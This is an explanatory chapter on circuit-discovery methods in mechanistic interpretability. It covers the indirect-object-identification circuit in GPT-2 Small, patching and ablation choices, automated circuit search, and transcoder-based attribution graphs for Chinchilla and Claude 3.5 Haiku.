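A circuit study starts from one behaviour and looks for the parts of the model that produce it, rather than listing everything the model represents. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small, illustrates each of the five steps in the roadmap of Rai and colleagues. Other researchers have since re-examined the IOI circuit many times, and their results show what can go wrong at each step.

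### Choosing a behaviour and a dataset

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Each sentence introduces two people and then repeats one of the names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to choose "Mary", the indirect object, over "John", the subject. A simple algorithm solves the task by finding the names, discarding the repeated one, and outputting the other.

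They scored the model by the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, so at this score the model makes "Mary" e^3.56, or about 35, times as likely as "John". The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, but its accuracy can be lower because another word can be more likely than both names. The right name had an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names, but not why it expects a name.

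The study also needed sentences for comparison. Wang and colleagues used the same templates with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so there is no right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* why this choice matters: the experiments detect only those components that respond to the difference between the two sentences. For the sentence about Mary and John, a researcher could choose among these comparisons:

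| Names in the comparison sentence | What differs from "Mary and John … John" |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | The position of the right answer |
| John and Mary … Mary | The name that is the right answer |
| Mary and John … Mary | Both the name and its position |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and whether any name occurs twice |

A name should come next in all of these, so none of them would reveal a component that detects when a name should come next.

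Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* how much the choice of comparison sentences can change the result. When they used sentences with three new names, one of the circuit's induction heads ranked second in importance among 144 attention heads. When they only swapped the two names, all four of the circuit's induction heads ranked below 26th. A researcher who started with the swapped names might have concluded that induction heads play no part in the task.

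### Defining the graph

The next step is to decide what counts as a node. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues used these heads as nodes and counted each head separately at each token position. Their final circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, but only 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position.

The researchers left the feed-forward blocks running normally and didn't try to explain them. In early tests, removing any single feed-forward block except the first did little harm, but removing every block after the first left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads pass information about names to each other, but not how the feed-forward blocks help them do it.

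Other graphs are possible. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) includes the feed-forward blocks as nodes, which gives 158 nodes and 32,491 edges because the residual stream links every component to all later ones. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses features from sparse autoencoders as nodes instead. Its circuits agree closely with the one made of heads, but the circuit for sentences beginning with "Mary and John" differs slightly from the circuit for those beginning with "John and Mary". The original study treated the two orders as one task with one mechanism.

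### Removing and restoring activations

With the graph fixed, the researcher has to find the nodes that matter. Activation patching does this by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence, and the researcher saves its activations.
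2. In the corrupted run, it processes the comparison sentence.
3. In the patched run, it processes one of the two sentences again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with its value from the other run.

The patched run can go in either direction. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run, known as noising, tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run, known as denoising, tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Researchers often report the second kind of result as a fraction:

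restored fraction = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

where LD is the logit difference. If the clean run scores 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −1.75, the component has restored a quarter of the behaviour.

It is tempting to treat the two directions as mirror images, but they can give opposite answers. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two components, A and B, that feed into a third:

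| What the third component needs | Corrupt A in a clean run | Restore A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | The behaviour breaks | Nothing changes |
| Either A or B | Nothing changes | The behaviour returns |

Both patterns occur in the IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero) raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth. The circuit's nine early heads, which detect the repeated name, showed the reverse pattern. Restoring any one of them had almost no effect, because the comparison sentence has no repeated name to detect. But when the researchers corrupted heads in clean runs, all nine ranked among the 26 most important. Researchers who tested in only one direction would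 have underrated either the early heads or some of the late ones.

A component that restores the behaviour may perform little of the computation behind it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize", because that activation already reflects the information the head copied.

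### What to put in place of an activation

The simplest ablation sets an activation to zero, but this also removes its average value, which later components may depend on. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

They instead used averages calculated over the three-name sentences. An average keeps what those sentences have in common and removes what varies. For example, if a head always outputs some name, its average still indicates "a name" but not which one. They averaged only over sentences from the same template, because the fifth word might be a name in one template and a verb in another.

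Averages can also be unnatural. On the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found, the average of the seven points is the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day. Later layers may never have received anything like it in training, so a drop in performance might only show that they handle strange inputs badly. Resampling avoids this by using the activation from another real sentence, such as one that mentions Thursday, so the replacement lies on the circle. But it gives later layers specific wrong information instead of no information, so the result depends on which sentence the researcher picks. The other activations also still come from the original sentence, and the model may never naturally produce that combination.

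Adding random noise to the input is riskier than swapping words. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name in IOI sentences, one attention head that helps the model detect the repetition appeared to be harmful, and its normal attention pattern largely disappeared. In a separate test of factual knowledge in GPT-2 XL, certain feed-forward layers looked two to five times as important with noise as they did when the researchers swapped subjects. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results with noise are illusory, but they recommend swapping words because the model then processes an ordinary sentence.

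The replacement value also affects which behaviour the circuit has to explain. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) demonstrate this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection supplies an attention head with the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves these positions unchanged, so the connection seems unnecessary, while setting it to zero removes them, so it seems essential, and neither result is wrong. For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest replacing values with zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and with averages if it should cover only the choice between names.

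### Why researchers prefer the logit difference

To study how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John", it is better to measure a patch's effect by the difference between their logits than by the probability of "Mary", even though the probability is the simplest measure. Suppose a component raises both logits by 1. The probability of "Mary" goes up, although the component does nothing to choose between the two names, while the logit difference stays the same.

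Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 2% in the corrupted run. Restoring a component that works against "Mary" can lower this by at most two percentage points, which is easy to miss, whereas the logit difference can keep falling. Two heads in the IOI circuit lower the score for the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, they found both heads using the logit difference but only one using probability.

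However, the logit difference ignores every word except the two it compares. If a patch made the model predict "the" but left "Mary" 35 times as likely as "John", the score wouldn't change. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence would detect the new prediction because it compares whole distributions. Rai and colleagues recommend the logit difference in general but consider KL divergence a reasonable alternative.

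### Path patching: working back from the output

Patching single heads wasn't enough to find the whole circuit. Using different corruptions and metrics, Zhang and Nanda never detected more than one of the three heads that contribute most to outputting the right name. One difficulty is that changing a head also changes every later component that reads from it. A head that affects the output may do so directly, or only by supplying information to another head.

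Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these possibilities. To measure how one head directly affects a chosen receiver, they:

1. Saved the model's activations on an IOI sentence and on the matching three-name sentence.
2. Ran the IOI sentence again with the head set to its three-name value and all other heads frozen at their IOI values. The feed-forward blocks ran as usual.
3. Recorded what the receiver would have got as its input in this run.
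4. Ran the IOI sentence once more with only that input changed, and measured the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads stops the effect from travelling through them. With the final output as the receiver, patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference. Wang and colleagues called these three name mover heads. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large rise, so these two normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

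They then made the name movers' queries the receiver, to find out what tells these heads where to attend. This led to four heads in layers 7 and 8, and repeating the procedure on those led to heads in still earlier layers. The search ended with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Number of heads | Apparent job in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
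| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
| Induction | 4 | Provide the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, direct the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
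| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute to the answer once the name movers are gone |

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the last class by accident. To check whether they had missed any name movers, they removed the three they knew of at once, expecting the model to fail. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They ran path patching again with those three removed and found other heads contributing to the answer. They kept the eight whose effect was above 2%, a threshold they admit was arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. The other four vary, and one mostly promotes the subject, which is the wrong name.

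Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and it is a serious problem for localisation because it makes important components look unimportant. It is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of another model in which other components made up for about 70% of what the researchers had removed. At that rate, ablating a component that adds 1 to a logit lowers the logit by only 0.3. The effect is still visible, but ranking components by ablation will underrate this one.

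It isn't clear why models do this. Wang and colleagues suggested that it comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so favours having spares. More recent work questions whether all the backup heads are spares. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much each head's effect changed when they removed the name movers. For three of the four heads that most resemble name movers, it changed by at most 0.02, so these heads contribute about the same with or without the name movers. Three of the other backup heads did become more useful, and a fourth, 11.2, went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. These figures include indirect effects, whereas the original study selected the heads by their direct effect on the output, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. But the newer results make it harder to describe the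 eight heads as a group that becomes active only when the name movers are removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a different explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They varied the signal in an important component from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer. The contribution often followed a straight line:

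contribution = b + γλ

Suppose b is 1 and γ is −1.5. In normal operation, the later component contributes −0.5, which counts slightly against the right answer. When a researcher removes the signal, it contributes +1. It appears to compensate for the removal, although the same formula determines its output in both cases.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this rule mainly on four models that judged statements true or false, where 68 of 81 later components fitted it. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted it, all with a negative slope. Head 11.2 changed as one would expect of a component with a negative slope. But Ahmad and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they present the rule as the single explanation of self-repair. Three of the ten IOI heads didn't fit it, and Rushing and Nanda had earlier concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have one mechanism.

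### Searching automatically

Path patching took a great deal of manual work even in a small model. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It starts with the complete graph and works from the output back towards the input, repeating these steps:

1. Replace the value on one edge with its value from a corrupted run.
2. Measure how far the model's output moves, for example by KL divergence.
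3. If the change is smaller than a chosen threshold, leave the edge out for the rest of the search. Otherwise, put it back.

The researcher chooses the threshold, and a higher one gives a smaller circuit. Redundancy is a problem too. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, ACDC can remove the one it tests first without any effect, but then has to keep the other. Which edge ends up in the circuit therefore depends on the order of the search.

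ACDC is also slow, because it needs a separate run for every edge, and even GPT-2 Small has tens of thousands. Edge attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass calculates gradients, which describe how much the score would respond to a very small change in each activation. The method assumes that the score keeps responding at the same rate:

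estimated effect = gradient × change in activation

If the gradient is 0.5 and the activation changes by 2 between the clean and corrupted runs, the estimated effect is 1.

The estimate fails when the score is flat at the starting point. Suppose the score stays at zero until an activation reaches 1, then rises one for one with the activation. If the activation goes from 0 to 2, the score rises by 1. But the gradient at the start is 0, so the estimated change is 0 × 2 = 0, and the search would discard an edge that matters.

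In 2024, Hanna and colleagues addressed this by adding integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two runs. At activations of 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the gradients in this example are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in activation, 2, gives the correct effect of 1. Calculating a gradient at each point takes more computation than calculating just one, but far less than testing every edge separately.

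Automated search doesn't settle how large the circuit is. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used the version with integrated gradients to find IOI circuits that recover a given share of a model's performance:

| Share of performance recovered | Edges needed, ordinary model | Edges needed, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
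| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a target of 85%, the two models seem to have equally simple circuits, but at 95% one circuit is eight times as large as the other. A circuit's size therefore means little unless the reader knows what target the researcher set. Nobody could explain 16,000 edges one at a time, so a more faithful circuit may be less useful for understanding the model.

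Automated methods are worth using to narrow down a large graph, but they might not have found everything in the original study. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads because they had guessed what the name movers did and removed them all at once. A method that ranks edges by their separate effects doesn't test that combination. It also outputs only a list of connections, and researchers still have to work out what they do.

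### Working out what each head does

The name movers show how a researcher goes from a list of heads to an explanation. Wang and colleagues first looked at where these heads attend from the end of the sentence, and found that on average 59% of their attention went to the right name. This suggested two claims, that the heads attend to a name and that they copy it to the output.

If the heads copy what they attend to, then the more they attend to a name, the more strongly they should write in its favour. Across 500 examples, the correlation was above 0.81. This correlation might hold only for IOI sentences, so Wang and colleagues also tested copying directly from the weights. They took the residual stream at a name after the first feed-forward block, multiplied it by the head's output-value matrix and converted the result into scores for every token. This simulates what the head would write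 if it attended only to that name. They defined the copy score as how often the name itself appeared among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The copy score is good evidence because it could easily have come out low. But it tests only copying and doesn't show why the heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". For the negative name movers, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the matrix and got a score of 98%, so these heads suppress whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this suppression makes the model less confident, which reduces the penalty for its mistakes.

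The S-inhibition heads explain where the name movers attend. They might pass on the message "avoid John" or the message "avoid the second name in the sentence". To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the order of the first two names, for example, makes the position wrong but leaves the identity of the subject right. They combined such changes and measured the logit difference:

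| Information about the subject's name | Position correct | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The heads send both kinds of information, but the position matters more. When it is wrong, the model prefers "John" even if the information about the name is right. A simple sum fits the table with an average error of about 7% of the original score:

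logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

P is 1 if the position is correct and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the name is correct, −1 if it is reversed, and 0 if it is random.

This experiment makes the algorithm of discarding repeated names more specific by showing that the model mostly uses pointers to positions in the sentence. These pointers seem to be relative, because adding words to the start of the sentence barely changed the score. The induction heads have an unexpected role. They help to indicate where the repeated name first appeared instead of continuing an earlier sequence, so their label alone would be misleading about what they do in this task.

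Some other roles have weaker support. Wang and colleagues confirmed that two duplicate token heads attend to earlier copies of a token in random text, but they didn't have time to examine the weights to learn how these heads detect a match. They also didn't explain the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads.

### Comparing the circuit with the whole model

To evaluate the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. It did less well on their hardest completeness test, which looks for parts that the circuit leaves out. More than one circuit can also score well. A smaller version with only 13 heads, which left out all the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference.

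The 87% also depends heavily on how it is measured. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes. Scores were lower when they used resampling instead of averages, and when they ablated heads at every token instead of only at specified ones. Scores were much higher when they removed edges instead of whole heads. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which specifies particular edges at particular tokens, had a median score well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name by a larger margin than the full model did.

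The percentage of the full model's score that a circuit achieves also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model scores 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit scores 3 and 2. Averaging the scores first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores first, which gave lower figures on the real data. Miller and colleagues also found that the percentages varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples.

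The heads outside the circuit also matter, in a way that testing the circuit by itself can't reveal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit is working, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is removed.

Researchers can also test a circuit by using it to predict new behaviour. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The prediction succeeded, though Wang and colleagues admit that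 someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. The simple algorithm does not fully explain the result, because it would discard both names and have no answer, while the model was still right more than three-quarters of the time.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) looked into this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using similar sentences. They compared the full model with the circuit alone:

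| Sentences | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "John" twice, "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "John" twice, "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

On the new sentences, the circuit performs better than the full model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test itself. The circuit includes the paths that detect a repeated name at the second "John", but not those that would do the same for "Mary". The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, so the circuit can detect only the repetition that leads to the right answer, while the full model is not restricted in this way.

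They then searched for circuits on the new sentences. The circuits they found used all the same heads and kept 92% of the original edges when both names occurred twice, and 85% when "Mary" occurred three times. The main additions were edges from the extra names. The heads that Wang and colleagues identified therefore seem to matter beyond the original templates, but the three-step algorithm doesn't fully describe what the model does with them.

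## Tracing circuits in larger models

The IOI study took a lot of manual work on a model with 144 attention heads. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads. The number of connections grows much faster than the number of heads, because each component can read from all earlier ones. The graph of GPT-2 Small that includes feed-forward blocks has 32,491 connections, or edges, and the same count for Chinchilla is about 40 million. ACDC runs the model once for every edge, so it would be too slow to be practical at that size.

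### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether circuit analysis could work on Chinchilla. They studied how the model, once it has worked out the answer to a multiple-choice question, gives the matching letter. A smaller 7-billion-parameter version couldn't do this. It scored 26%, about chance, when it had to give the letter, and 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers. Chinchilla scored 68% with letters and 65% with text.

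The researchers measured how much each component directly adds to the score for the right letter, instead of testing every edge. This takes only one run of the model per question. Forty-five components (32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward blocks) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's letter.

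The most interesting of these were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right letter and copy it to the output. Other heads, called content gatherers, carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, which guides where the correct letter heads attend.

Lieberum and colleagues found the heads fairly successfully, but had more trouble working out what information they use. For ordinary questions, three dimensions of a correct-letter head's queries and keys were enough to tell the four options apart. These dimensions seemed to encode an option's position in the list, which shouldn't depend on its label. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance, so the heads seem to rely partly on the familiar letters themselves.

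The study also covered only the last part of the circuit and left out how Chinchilla determines the correct answer. It treated each feed-forward block as a single unit, so it did not show what the neurons inside do. Lieberum and colleagues described the work as very labour-intensive and called for more automation.

### Replacing the feed-forward blocks

Features are easier to interpret than whole heads or blocks, but circuits are hard to trace through SAE features. Suppose one SAE feature represents Dallas in an early layer and another represents Texas in a later one. The feed-forward blocks between them combine the Dallas feature with everything else in the residual stream and apply a nonlinear function, so how much the Dallas feature contributes to the Texas feature depends on what else is present.

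Transcoders, which several groups developed in 2024, avoid this problem. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs an activation, a transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, using a few features from a large learned set. Each feature reads from the residual stream with one fixed vector and writes to it with another, so a dot product gives how strongly one feature drives a later one.

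Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer's feed-forward block and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), summing over layers k up to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) contains the feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of the feed-forward block.

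The cross-layer design makes circuits shorter because models often repeat the same information across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of length seven that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. But shortening the paths can hide real steps. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other across layers, which the cross-layer version can't show.

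Replacing all the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder produces a replacement model, a more readable approximation of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because the researchers excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Even so, the replacement model is too inaccurate to use in place of the original without corrections.

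### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues make those corrections separately for each prompt. Their procedure produces an attribution graph, which shows how features lead to one output token:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns and normalisation factors.
2. Replace the feed-forward blocks with transcoder features, and add error terms to make up for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their saved values.
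3. Calculate the direct influence of each active feature, input token and error term on later features and on the output.
4. Prune the graph to the most influential nodes and edges.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones together.

After the second step, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original. The error terms guarantee this, so the matching output isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

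The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is the source's activation multiplied by how well its output, when it arrives, matches what the target reads:

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ) · e_t, summing over the layers ℓ to which s writes before t reads

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s(ℓ) is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the vector the target reads with. The matrix J(ℓ) describes how the written vector changes as it passes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

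Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and writes the vector (1, 0) at a single layer. A "Texas" feature at the end of the sentence reads with the vector (0.2, 0.6). The only route between them is an attention head that gives the token "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.5 and turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). The vector that arrives is (0, 0.5), and its dot product with (0.2, 0.6) is 0.3, so the influence of the "Dallas" feature on the "Texas" feature is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

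The influences on a feature add up. If the Dallas feature contributes 1.2 to the Texas feature, a "state" feature contributes 0.5 and an error term contributes −0.2, the total is 1.5. This is above the threshold of 1, so the Texas feature is active at a strength of 1.5. Without the Dallas feature, the total would be 0.3 and the Texas feature would be off. This prediction assumes that the attention head would still give the token a weight of 0.5, although in the real model it might attend elsewhere.

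The addition is exact only before the threshold. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of image models, similarly notes that in transcoders that keep only the k strongest features, the sum equals a feature's activation only if the feature is among those k.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph has to be pruned. To measure a node's influence on the output, Ameisen and colleagues rescale every node's inputs so that their absolute sizes add up to 1, multiply the shares along each path from the node to the output, and add up the products. If "Texas" provides 60% of the input to "say Austin", which provides 50% of the input to the output, this path contributes 0.3. If "Texas" also provides 10% of the output's input directly, its total influence is 0.4.

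The researcher then chooses how much of the total influence to keep. For one prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, the results were:

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes the graph still explains. Pruning makes a graph easier to read but leaves more out, and many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

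Researchers therefore combine features by hand into "supernodes". When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers treated the three features as one. They tried to automate this step, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed, so the simple diagrams in their papers depend partly on their judgement.

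### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning. The swap shows that the intermediate step affects the answer, but not how much the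 shortcut contributes.

The model also planned rhymes. It followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the final word only if the researchers did it at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time, often with a different sentence leading up to it.

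Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder lacks features for some of the words, or the model doesn't always plan, and researchers can't tell which from the graphs.

For the sum 36 + 59, the model used parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, while another determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which is still in the nineties but ends in 8, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the account is incomplete. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

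The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as citations where the year of publication can be calculated from the journal's founding year and the volume number. Replacing it with a feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Lindsey and colleagues could not fully explain how the model detects that such a text requires addition, or how it selects the numbers.

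The researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are selected successes, and even these explain only a small part of what the model does on each prompt.

The intervention tests are also easier to pass than they seem. The researchers fix the feed-forward outputs at precalculated values up to a chosen layer, so within those layers a feature's direct effect on the next feature matches the graph almost automatically. The later indirect effects and the change in the model's answer are more informative. To change the answer, the researchers often had to push features to negative values instead of just switching them off, which suggests that the graphs captured only part of the mechanism.

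### Error terms and unexplained attention

Error terms influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what causes them or what they mean. They are most common on unusual text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

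The graph also omits inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off. Researchers can add inactive features to the graph, but only if they already suspect which ones matter.

Circuits built from neurons have no error terms. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by using the output of the feed-forward block, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features with RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model constant while it calculates gradients. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in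 their experiments.

Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons on measures of interpretability and reconstruction. The two results are compatible, since a circuit can consist of few neurons even if each is hard to label. For simple tasks like verb agreement, it makes sense to try neurons first because they don't require training a transcoder.

Arora and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns when they trace neuron circuits, so their graphs can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended there. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The attribution graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally" again.

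The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature that is active after "(b)". The graph did not show how the model had picked that option. The older study of Chinchilla was laborious, but it explained more about this choice because it included the heads that carry information from the right answer.

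Ameisen and colleagues suggested explaining attention through pairs of features, one at the token that attends and the other at the token it attends to. The number of pairs grows quickly. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs to consider for a single head. Later in 2025, Kamath and colleagues took up the idea of tracing attention through interactions between features.

Much of the work from 2026 still leaves attention unexplained. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, calls explaining attention a separate and harder problem. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a model that processes images and text, but also freezes attention. In May, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published HeadVis, an interactive tool for examining what attention heads do. It can help a researcher investigate a head that looks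 important, but the work is still manual.

### One prompt or a whole task

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, while the IOI circuit is supposed to explain a task across many sentences. Each has different uses and risks:

| | Circuit for one prompt | Circuit for a task |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Completing the sentence about Dallas with "Austin" | Choosing between two names in IOI sentences |
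| Preparation | Choose a prompt and an output token | Define the task and write many examples |
| Main use | Finding steps that nobody predicted | Finding parts that matter across examples |
| Main risk | The explanation may not apply to the next prompt | Averages may hide different mechanisms |

Similar prompts often activate different features, which makes it hard to build a task circuit by combining many graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into narrower features. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of 27 multilingual features were active in all three languages. Only 10 of them appeared in all three pruned graphs, so comparing only the graphs would have made the shared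 mechanism look smaller than it was.

Another approach is to ignore the prompt and calculate fixed connections between features from the vectors with which they write and read. Many of the strongest connections turn out to be meaningless, because they join features that are never active at the same time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore weight each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

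adjusted weight = (average of a_s · a_t) / (average of a_t) × fixed weight

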